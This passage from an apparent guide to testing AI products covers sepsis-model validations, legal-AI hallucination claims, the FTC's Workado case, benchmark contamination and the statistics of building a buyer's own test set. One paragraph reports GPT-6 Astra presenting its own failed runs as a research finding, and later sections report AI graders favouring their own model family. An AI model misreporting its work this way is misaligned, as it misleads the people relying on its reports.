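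| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan's score was just below Epic's range, Oregon's was within it, and the other two sites' scores were above it. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the new one scored higher at every site.

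The test was worth running even though it confirmed Epic's figure, because a hospital cannot work out from an AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the study, about 41 developed sepsis. The model caught 60% of them, or 25. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or 163 people, so only 25 of the 188 flagged patients (13%) had sepsis. The right cut-off for alerts also differed widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed many more cases.

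The vendor's figure also excluded some patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital that is slow to run blood tests benefits less from the product, regardless of the product's AUROC.

One weakness of the study is that clinicians could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly from those orders. This could have inflated the model's measured performance. However, the sites recorded no more sepsis after the switch than before.

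Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained the new version on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the results, and the health system had not yet considered putting it into use. The AUROC was 0.89, against 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's own validation. At the setting that catches 60% of cases, 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with the 14% to 20% Epic had reported.

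Here, too, a buyer would want results by patient group, because the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure also covered emergency patients who went home the same day, who made up about two thirds of the visits. Few of them had sepsis, and most were easy to rule out. The overall AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on how sepsis was defined.

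Dutta and colleagues suggest that Epic's figures held up because the hospital had trained the model on its own data. If they are right, a buyer should test the version it will use, after any local training, on records from a later period. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an editorial published with the 2021 study raised the concern that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models themselves. Five health systems have since checked the new version, which is more complex.

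Other hospitals have been slower to act on these results. In August 2025 Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one. By then, outside tests had been showing poor results for the old version for four years.

### Claims of near-perfect accuracy

Epic's fact sheet gave a range, but some vendors have promised lawyers near perfection. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study from Stanford and Yale, quotes legal research companies that advertised their products in 2023 as "eliminating" hallucinations (false statements made up by a language model) or as giving "hallucination-free" citations. The products search a legal database, then use a language model to write an answer from the documents they find.

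*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) tested these claims. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so more than 34% of the time. All three made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, which is consistent with the more modest claim that searching a database reduces hallucinations.

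The definition matters here as much as it did for sepsis. infoDOCKET (2024), a news site for librarians, describes the two kinds of answer that the researchers treated as hallucinations: those that get the law or a fact wrong, and those that state the law correctly but cite a source that does not support it. A vendor could guarantee that every case it cites exists and still give many answers of the second kind, so the guarantee would do little to protect a lawyer who relies on such a citation in court.

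Thomson Reuters responded within days, saying it was committed to research and to industry partnerships that make AI safer and more trustworthy. Its products may have changed a good deal since spring 2024, so a law firm choosing one today should not rely on these percentages, though it can still learn from how far apart they were. Akerlof's remedy of brand names would not have helped, because one product had twice the error rate of another under the same company's name.

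A small test is enough to refute a false claim of perfection. A product that is wrong 17% of the time has about a 2% chance (0.83²⁰) of answering 20 independent questions without a mistake. A law firm could therefore expose a false "hallucination-free" claim in an afternoon. Finding out whether the true error rate is 17% or 12% would take far more questions.

The gap was larger still in a case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in April 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2025), the complaint concerned a claim that the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Guessing would score 50% if half of the texts in such a test came from AI.

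The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing, although Workado said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The tool might therefore have done better for a university checking essays than for a publisher checking articles. Either buyer could have tested the tool on its own kind of text with very little data. A score of 53% on 50 texts has a standard error of about 7 points, much smaller than the 45-point gap between that score and the advertised figure.

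Workado settled, and the FTC announced the final order in August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of AI detectors unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It also requires the company to keep that evidence and to email eligible customers about the settlement. The order came too late for customers who had already relied on the tool, and it does not bind other vendors of AI detectors.

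### General-purpose models on private work

None of these vendors had based its claim on a public benchmark, but developers of general-purpose models usually do. The closest thing to a direct comparison between public and private items comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from Scale AI. A model has to add a feature or fix a bug in a real codebase without breaking anything else. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files.

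*SWE-Bench Pro* has 731 public tasks from open-source projects and 276 private ones from the code of 18 startups, according to Scale Labs. It uses the startups' code, obtained through partnership agreements, because earlier benchmarks drew on public projects that were also in the models' training data. The public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage commercial developers from training on them, which should narrow any gap between public and private scores that contamination causes.

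Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones at launch. This 4.9-point drop does not show that the model had memorised public code, because chance alone could have produced it. The standard errors are 1.5 points for the public score and 2.3 for the private one, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.4 points on the difference. Scale AI also describes the private tasks as harder, and their startup code may well differ from the public tasks' open-source code in ways unrelated to memorisation.

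OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks later rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Hanks in *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide from a company that sells coding tools, OpenAI then audited the tasks for faults and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Wombatech, a website that compares published scores, listed these leading results in June 2026.

| Tasks and set-up | Model | Score |
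|---|---|---|
| Public, Anthropic's own set-up | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% |
| Public, Scale AI's standard set-up | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% |
| Private, Scale AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.1% |

The table does not show how far any one model's score falls on private code, because each row has a different model. The first row also has a different set-up (the software that lets the model read files and run commands), so the 33-point gap between the first and last rows cannot be attributed to private code alone.

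Scale AI's results over time suggest that most of the improvement in public scores was real. In its own runs, the leading public score rose from 23.3% to 59.1%, a factor of about 2.5. On the private tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 2.6 times as high as Opus 4.1 had at launch. If developers had mainly been learning the public tasks, the private score should have risen much less. Changes to Scale AI's set-up may have helped raise both scores.

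Epoch AI, the research organisation that made FrontierMath, has tested models on its own office work, such as designing charts, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

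This tie matched the public ranking. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Fable 5.1 had 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index would not have misled a buyer about how the two models compared on Epoch's work.

Epoch's private test might still have overestimated both models. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. On the other hand, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and now partly automates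 that step.

A month later, Epoch's results no longer agreed with the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models. They were again nearly level on the index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard either.

A gap of 17 points would matter to most buyers, but it comes from few tasks. Suppose there were again 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied across them with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). The standard error of the average gap would then be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The lead would be just over twice that, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

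Epoch's ranking is also specific to the kind of work Epoch tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the same models on 206 tasks, developed with 14 specialist partners, from fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. An investment firm that had relied on Epoch's ranking might have picked the weaker model for its purposes.

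Some of this is visible without a private test. Lee's breakdown of the index for the previous pair shows GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. A buyer of coding tools should at least check the public coding scores before concluding that two models are equal.

### Who ran the tests, and which results get published

Mass General Brigham's silent trial is the clearest example of a buyer's private test, because the hospital system tested the product on its own patients before deciding whether to use it. The other hospitals were also Epic's customers, but the four-site study took place after they had switched to the new version, and the 2021 study was research rather than part of a purchase. Epoch comes close to being a buyer running a private test, since it uses these models and tested them on its own work, but it also evaluates AI professionally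 and wanted to publish the results. The remaining cases are less similar, since university researchers tested the legal tools, a regulator acted against Workado, and Scale AI sells evaluations.

These cases cannot show how often vendors exaggerate, because failures are more likely than successes to become public. A regulator announces the claims it challenges, but not those it investigates and finds sound. Researchers have more reason to write up a widely used product that fails than one that works as described. A company that tests five products and buys the best has no reason to publish the results.

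The hospital studies show how a good result can be overlooked even when it is published. At least four trade outlets covered the 2021 failure, two of them with "worse than claimed" or "falls short" in the headline. When the new version matched Epic's figures, Wong and colleagues said so in the discussion at the end of their paper. Their abstract reasonably stresses differences between hospitals and the number of false alarms, but someone who read only the abstract would not learn that Epic had been right.

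Vendors have the opposite bias, because they would gladly publicise a customer's test that confirmed their figures. A buyer cannot calculate how far the two biases offset each other.

### Which errors the tests caught

Tests on unseen data were good at catching large overstatements and models that didn't fit the buyer's needs. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy and the promises of hallucination-free research were so overstated that almost any fair test would have exposed them. Epic's first sepsis model was a poor fit for the Michigan hospital, which needed early warnings and defined sepsis differently than Epic did. The benefits agency could expect to catch both kinds of error with a modest sample of its own letters.

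Buyers also learned things from the tests that vendors' figures didn't show, such as which alert level suits a particular hospital. This information was useful whether or not the vendor's claim held, so money spent on a test that confirms the claim isn't wasted.

No case isolates overfitting to public benchmarks. Epic, the legal research companies and Workado were not citing public benchmark scores, so their failures cannot be evidence of it. Epoch's tasks differ from benchmark questions in so many ways that a model could do worse on them without having seen a benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro comes closest, but its private tasks are harder and its one like-for-like comparison is too small to rule out chance. The GSM1k arithmetic study is better designed to isolate overfitting because it used new problems matched to those in a public benchmark.

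The case for secrecy is therefore weaker than the case for testing on one's own data. The hospitals learned what they did because they used their own records and their own clinical standards for what counted as sepsis. Hiding the records from Epic kept the test fair, but no one has run the same test with published records to see how much difference the secrecy made. The argument for keeping the agency's letters secret still rests mainly on what happened to published benchmarks.

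## Building the test set from the buyer's own work

The hospitals that tested Epic's models already held detailed patient records. The benefits agency has an archive of scanned claims letters and must turn part of it into a test of 300 letters with correct answers. Several choices in building this test can change which product wins.

### State the decision

The agency first writes down the decision that the test should inform, such as "decide which of four bidders' products, if any, should send letters to the applications desk or the appeals desk without a clerk checking them". This wording specifies the task and leaves the agency free to buy nothing. "Find the best AI for our letters" is too vague to guide any later choice.

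Two 2026 NIST drafts on AI testing also start with objectives. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January, is mainly for technical staff but should also inform procurement. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* describes a method for designing a custom assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation starts from its own goals, then picks "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. NIST took comments on this second draft until October 2026.

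Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. For the agency, these would mean stating the decision, building the set of letters, running the products and working out what the scores justify. The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, it warns that a measure which becomes a target can stop being a good measure (Goodhart's law), and it recommends combining several methods, including real-world testing. A set of old letters can't show, for example, whether caseworkers notice when the software sends them the wrong letter.

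### Count the kinds of letter, then sample

The agency's post includes typed and handwritten applications, typed and handwritten appeals, and letters that contain both an appeal and a new application. It needs to know how common each kind is, and it needs enough examples of each to see how the products handle it.

One pass through the archive can provide both. A clerk draws letters at random from the past year's scans and records each one's type. The scans should be the mailroom's, made before anyone sorted the post, because the appeals desk's files would leave out every appeal that a clerk sent to the wrong desk. Those appeals are probably among the hardest letters to sort. Random drawing also keeps the test close to real use, as a US federal rule discussed later requires agencies to do.

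If 4% of letters are mixed, the clerk has to go through about 1,500 letters to find 60 mixed ones. Those 1,500 will include about 825 typed applications. The agency keeps a random 60 of these and a random 60 of each of the other three kinds. A plain random sample of 300 letters would be easier to draw, but only about 12 would be mixed.

### Weight the scores by workload and by cost

The test has 60 letters of each kind, so mixed letters make up a far larger share of it than of the agency's post, and a plain average would give them too much weight. The agency instead multiplies each kind's score by that kind's share of the post and adds up the results. The figures for these two products are invented.

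| Kind of letter | Share of post | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed application | 55% | 95% | 85% |
| Handwritten application | 25% | 90% | 80% |
| Typed appeal | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Handwritten appeal | 6% | 65% | 85% |
| Mixed | 4% | 50% | 75% |
| Plain average | | 76% | 83% |
| Weighted by share of post | | 88.7% | 83.9% |

B's plain average is 7 points higher than A's. But when each category is weighted by its share of the real post, A leads by almost 5 points because it is better at the applications that make up 80% of the work. A's weighted score is 0.55 × 95 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.06 × 65 + 0.04 × 50 = 88.65.

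That still treats all mistakes as equally bad. In a week of 10,000 letters, A would misroute 525 applications and 610 letters that contain an appeal, while B would misroute 1,325 applications and 290 appeals. A misrouted application is delayed by a day, but a misrouted appeal may miss a legal deadline. B would misroute 800 more applications than A but 320 fewer appeals, so B is the better product if the agency considers a misrouted appeal more than 2.5 times as bad as a misrouted application.

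The agency's managers have to choose that ratio themselves, because statistics can't supply it. They should choose it before they see any scores, or they may settle on one that favours the bidder they already like. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, gives a similar example from hiring in its best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One employer may mainly want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out weak ones.

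Some letters are too rare for either kind of weighting. Suppose one letter in 2,000 is an appeal from someone whose payments have already stopped. A random sample of 1,500 letters has nearly an even chance of containing none, and a product could fail every such appeal while losing less than a tenth of a percentage point in the workload average. The agency can find these appeals through its payment records, draw 20 at random and report the results separately with their own minimum score, such as 19 out of 20.

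### Remove personal data without changing the task

Names, addresses and claim numbers rarely affect which desk should get a letter, so the agency can replace them with invented ones of the same form. Blacking them out is quicker but can make a letter look unlike real post. Dates need more care, because the gap between a decision and a reply may show that the letter is an appeal. Moving every date in a letter by the same number of days preserves the gap. A second person should then look for details that could identify someone without a name, such as a rare illness in a small village.

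To check whether the edits made the letters easier or harder to sort, the agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so the original letters never leave the building. If the model sorts 50 originals much better or worse than their edited copies, the edits have changed the task.

### Have two experts write the answers

The archive records where each letter went, but using those records as the answer key is risky because they include the original clerks' mistakes. The risk is greater if a bidder trains its product on the agency's past records, as hospitals did with Epic's second sepsis model, because a product that had learned the clerks' mistakes would score better for repeating them. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a paper on a programming benchmark, describes earlier work in which more capable models reproduced systematic labelling errors from their training data.

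Two experienced caseworkers should instead each label every letter without seeing the other's answers, the original routing or any product's output. Suppose they produce these results.

| | Expert 2: appeals desk | Expert 2: applications desk |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: appeals desk | 159 | 18 |
| Expert 1: applications desk | 12 | 111 |

They agree on 270 of 300 letters, or 90%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Expert 1 chose the appeals desk for 59% of letters and Expert 2 for 57%, so if both had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.59 × 0.57 + 0.41 × 0.43, or 51%, of the letters. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck the experts achieved:

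κ = (0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.79

A kappa of 0 means the experts agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as "substantial" agreement. Kappa also depends on the mix of letters. If both experts had sent only 10% of letters to the appeals desk, they would have agreed on 82% by chance, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.44.

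The experts then go through the 30 letters they disagree on. If most of these are mixed letters, the experts may disagree because nobody had decided where mixed letters belong. The agency can make a rule, for example that any letter containing an appeal goes to the appeals desk, and give the same rule to the bidders. If the experts still can't agree on a letter, the agency can keep it and have the key accept either desk, since dropping it would make the test easier than the job.

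### How a faulty key limits the scores

The 30 disagreements also give a rough estimate of how often one expert alone would be wrong. If both experts make mistakes independently at the same rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of letters. A 10% disagreement rate therefore implies that e is about 5%. At that rate, a key written by one expert would have around 16 wrong answers, while both experts would make the same mistake on only about one letter in the set. People who trained together tend to share mistakes, so the true number of shared mistakes is probably higher.

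If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect product would score 95%, so no honest bidder could expect to reach an acceptance threshold of 96%. Errors in the key also make products look more alike. If products' mistakes are unrelated to the key's errors, a product that is right 96% of the time scores 91.4% and one that is right 92% of the time scores 87.8%, so a 4-point gap shrinks to 3.6 points.

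Published test sets have similar problems. *BigO(Bench)* cites an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reviewed public benchmarks for extracting predefined fields from text, a task close to the agency's work with letters. Every benchmark it reviewed had a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent reference answers, and many apparent model errors were actually errors in the answer key.

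Errors in a test set matter more to a buyer when the products are nearly tied, as shortlisted products often are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites research in which high error rates could lead people to choose the worse model. *BigO(Bench)* cites a case in which better grading of HumanEval cut some scores by more than a quarter, but only nearly tied models changed rank.

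### Score the answers

Sorting letters is easy to score, because a program can check whether the product's answer exactly matches the key. But a product that writes "Appeals team" when the key has "appeals desk" would lose the point. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) studied this problem in tests where models answer questions about pictures. On one test, an AI grader accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that exact matching had marked wrong, which raised models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The grader checked only the rejected answers, so it could only raise scores, but the increase is large compared with the 1.4-point gap between the closest two models. The agency can avoid most of this problem by telling products to answer with one of two fixed codes.

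Suppose the buyer also wants a two-sentence summary of each letter for the caseworker. Many different summaries would be acceptable, so exact matching won't work. The experts can write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "names the decision that the claimant disputes", "gives the date of that decision" and "adds nothing that is not in the letter". They can then grade the summaries without knowing which product generated each one, but with four bidders and 300 letters, they would have 1,200 summaries to grade.

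Expert graders also disagree. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers compared 400 pairs of AI answers and chose the same verdict (first, second or tie) for 66.5% of them, a kappa of 0.48. The team had already excluded a third grader for poor quality. Specific criteria should produce better agreement than asking which answer is better, and the agency can check this by having both experts grade the same 50 summaries.

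Another AI model can grade all 1,200 cheaply, but such graders are biased. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge pairs of answers and found that each family gave its own members 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than the other families did. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 55.4% of verdicts. The models were fairly old and small, but both results are reasons to grade each summary on its own rather than in pairs.

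A rubric does not remove a grader model's preference for its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, so they knew which answers had failed. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, yet it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own work as in an unrelated model's. Most graders showed a much weaker bias, and a few judged their own work more harshly. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of five graders from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

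As a precaution, the agency can choose a grader from a model family that no bidder uses, but it first has to ask each bidder which model its product runs on.

### Check the AI grader against people

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, explains how to combine an AI grader with a smaller number of human grades. The method is worth using only if people agree well with each other on the criteria. The agency adjusts the grader's instructions using spare summaries, then draws letters at random from the test and has experts grade every product's summary of those letters. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per product and a kappa of at least about 0.6 between the grader and the experts. A grader with a kappa below roughly 0.4 isn't worth using.

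A good kappa does not make the grader's raw scores safe to compare, because kappa measures disagreement without showing whether the disagreements all favour the same product. In simulations with biased graders, Arawjo found that a yes-or-no grader with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false differences between equally good systems about 37% of the time.

Buyers can correct the grader's pass rates by measuring its error separately for each product. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts the grader's average error on the items people also graded from its pass rate on the full set. In this invented example, experts graded 60 summaries from each product, and product A runs on a model from the grader's own family.

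| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate, all 300 summaries | 84% | 80% |
| Grader's passes among the 60 | 51 | 48 |
| Experts' passes among the 60 | 45 | 47 |
| Grader's average error | +10 points | +1.7 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 74% | 78.3% |

The correction puts B ahead, but with 60 summaries it could be off by several points. The agency would therefore want more human grades before relying on the new order. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that experts' mistakes also carry over into the corrected scores.

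An AI grader's 300 grades also replace far fewer than 300 human grades. By a formula that Arawjo gives, a grader that barely meets the recommended minimum would make 60 human grades as informative as about 88, and a clearly better one would make them as informative as about 115. If the experts have time to grade 120 summaries per product, the agency may not need the grader.

### Pilot the test and look for bad items

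Before testing any bidder's product on the letters, the agency runs a trial with cheap models. The International Network advises starting with a few items to catch errors in the set-up, and adjusting prompts only on items left out of the final test. The clerk's 1,500 letters include plenty of spares for this. To check the 300 test letters, the agency can run several open-weight models on its own computers, so that no vendor receives the letters.

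Letters that every pilot model gets wrong deserve attention first, because the answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items where stronger models were less likely to match the key. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the rest. An AI model helped decide which answers were wrong, so the percentages are approximate. Counting how many of the ten best models gave answers that differed from the key worked nearly as well, and the agency could do this on a small scale.

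The buyer should not try to make the test harder by keeping only the letters that pilot models fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied that kind of filter to a well-known set of 50,000 images. Among the images that all 66 models got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the full set. Only 11% of them were the clear but difficult pictures the filter is meant to find. A good model will be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, whether the item is a photograph or a letter.

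When the experts recheck the failed letters, they should also recheck a random batch of the others, without knowing which ones failed. If they recheck only the failures, the pilot models' scores can rise but not fall. Rechecking can also introduce errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found a mathematics question where an expert had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one during a clean-up.

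Shared failures sometimes come from a change in the rules. Suppose the agency used to send requests to reconsider a decision to the applications desk, but since April has sent them to the appeals desk. If the experts labelled older letters by the old rule, models working from current instructions will all give the same answer and be marked wrong. Nearly all of these letters will date from before April. The experts should relabel them under the current rule.

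Letters that every model gets right can stay in the test set. Land and Bikel dropped the 8% of items on which all the general-purpose models gave the same answer, which makes sense when the only aim is to rank models. The agency also wants to know how often a product will sort its post correctly, and much of that post is easy. If every product sorts 200 of the 300 letters correctly and one of them gets 70 of the other 100, that product scores 90%. Without the easy letters it would score 70%, which would understate its accuracy on the agency's actual post. But if every model gets nearly everything right, the scans may show the answer, for instance because a clerk had already stamped "APPEALS" on the page.

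Staff who run short of handwritten appeals may add sample letters from advice websites to the set. The agency can spot these letters when products do much better on them than on its own appeals, or when a web search for a distinctive sentence finds the page. Claimants copy sample letters too, and a copied letter that arrived in the post belongs in the test because the agency will receive more like it next year.

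Asking caseworkers for good examples causes a different problem, because they remember the strangest and angriest letters. Products will usually score lower on these than on randomly chosen letters of the same kind. Nobody knows what share of the post such letters represent, so the agency can't weight them properly. They are still useful as a list of known difficulties, reported separately from the main score.

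### Freeze the set

Once the corrections are done, the agency stores the letters, answers, rubric, weights and scoring program together and stops changing them. It also records the exact version and instructions of any AI grader, because an unannounced update could change every summary's grade. The International Network recommends three-part version numbers. The first release would be 1.0.0. Correcting an answer would make it 1.0.1, adding a batch of letters would make it 1.1.0, and introducing a new set of letter types would make it 2.0.0.

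If a bidder's result later exposes an error in the answer key, the agency corrects the key, issues a new version and rescores every product. Otherwise it might score one bidder at 88% on the old key and another at 89% on the new one, and conclude that the second product is better when the difference came from the correction.

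## How many items are needed and how often they can be reused

Every product would have scored slightly differently on a different 300 letters from the same archive. The agency needs to know how large that difference could be before it rejects a product or prefers one to another. It also needs to know how soon the letters will stop being a reliable test, because vendors can learn something about them from every score it reports.

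### Margins of error

Suppose a product would sort 85% of all the agency's letters correctly. On a random sample of 100 letters, it might get 81, 85 or 90 right. The standard error used earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n), measures the typical size of this variation. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, a distance called the 95% margin.

| Letters | Standard error | 95% margin |
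|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 300 | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many letters.

The agency's set has 60 letters of each of five kinds, so it is not a simple random sample. To get the standard error of the weighted score, the agency multiplies each kind's standard error by its share of the post, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. The margins for products A and B in the earlier table of letter types are 3.8 and 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 and 4.2 for a simple random sample of 300. But the equal split reduces the margin on A's score for mixed letters from 28 points to 13.

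The agency can use the same reasoning to test a vendor's claim. If a product really is 95% accurate on the agency's letters, it will still get 92 or fewer out of 100 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 92 is only weak evidence against the claim. A score of 88 is strong evidence against it, because a product that accurate would get 88 or fewer right only about 0.4% of the time.

A perfect score also leaves the true error rate uncertain. A product that misroutes 1% of letters has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no mistakes on 300. As a rule of thumb, no errors in n items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n. An agency that receives 10,000 letters a week could therefore see a product score perfectly on 300 test letters and still misroute 100 letters a week.

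The simple margin formula is unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends methods designed for small samples. For the 20 rare appeals from people whose payments have stopped, the formula gives 95% plus or minus 9.6 points for a score of 19, a range that extends above 100%. An exact calculation gives a range from 75% to 99.9%. A product that sorts only 80% of such appeals correctly would still reach the agency's minimum of 19 about 7% of the time.

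### Comparing products letter by letter

Suppose two more products, C and D, each sort the same 200 randomly drawn letters.

| | D right | D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C right | 146 | 24 |
| C wrong | 10 | 20 |

Product C gets 170 of the 200 items right (85%) and product D gets 156 (78%), a gap of 7 points. If the agency treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, the margin of error on the gap is 7.6 points, so D could be the better product.

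That calculation does not use the fact that both products sorted the same letters. On 166 of them, both were right or both were wrong, so the gap depends only on the other 34, of which C alone got 24 right and D alone got 10. The agency can score each letter +1 if only C was right, −1 if only D was right and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the 7-point gap, and its standard error is √(34 − 14²/200)/200, or 2.9 points. The margin is now 5.6 points, which is smaller than the gap, so the evidence favours C. As a check, a fair coin tossed 34 times would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10, in either direction, only 2.4% of the time.

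Without pairing, the agency would have needed about 360 letters for the same margin. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls pairing a "free" gain in precision. Pairing improves precision because products tend to make errors on the same letters. The agency only has to keep each product's answer to every letter.

Comparing more products creates more chances for a false result. Four bidders make six pairs, and even if all four products are equally good, there is about a 20% chance that at least one pair will appear to differ at the usual 95% confidence level. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by six, so that a difference counts only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.8% of the time. C's lead over D would not meet this threshold. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026)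 compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

Before labelling any letters, the agency can calculate how many it needs to detect a given gap. With one run per letter, Miller's formula is n = 7.85 × v/d², where n is the number of letters, d is the true gap and v is the variance of the letter-by-letter difference. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 95% standard. The table assumes that two products differ on 17% of letters, as C and D did.

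| True gap between products | Letters needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 126 |
| 7 points | 264 |
| 5 points | 526 |
| 3 points | 1,475 |

Miller's own example, which uses different assumptions, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, and Miller suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. Few buyers can have experts label that many. With 300 randomly drawn letters, the agency can usually detect gaps of 7 points or more, which is enough to identify a poor product but not to tell two good ones apart.

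### Related letters and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the letters are independent. Suppose the 200 letters came from 50 claimants who wrote four each. A product that can't read one claimant's handwriting will probably fail on all four of that person's letters, so the set contains less information than 200 independent letters would. For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between results within a group. If r is 0.5, the factor here is 2.5, the 200 letters provide only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the margin at 85% accuracy rises from 4.9 to 7.8 points.

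The effect can be larger in published benchmarks. In Miller's calculation, allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The agency can avoid the problem by drawing only one letter per claimant.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a product may send the same letter to different desks on different days. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, points out that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. The agency can reduce this variation by running every letter several times and averaging the results:

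variance of the score = (variance between letters + average variance within a letter/K)/n

Here K is the number of runs. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty varies widely, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, so more runs can't make up for too few letters. Running 200 letters five times gives 200 groups of five related results, and treating them as 1,000 separate letters would make the margin of error too small.

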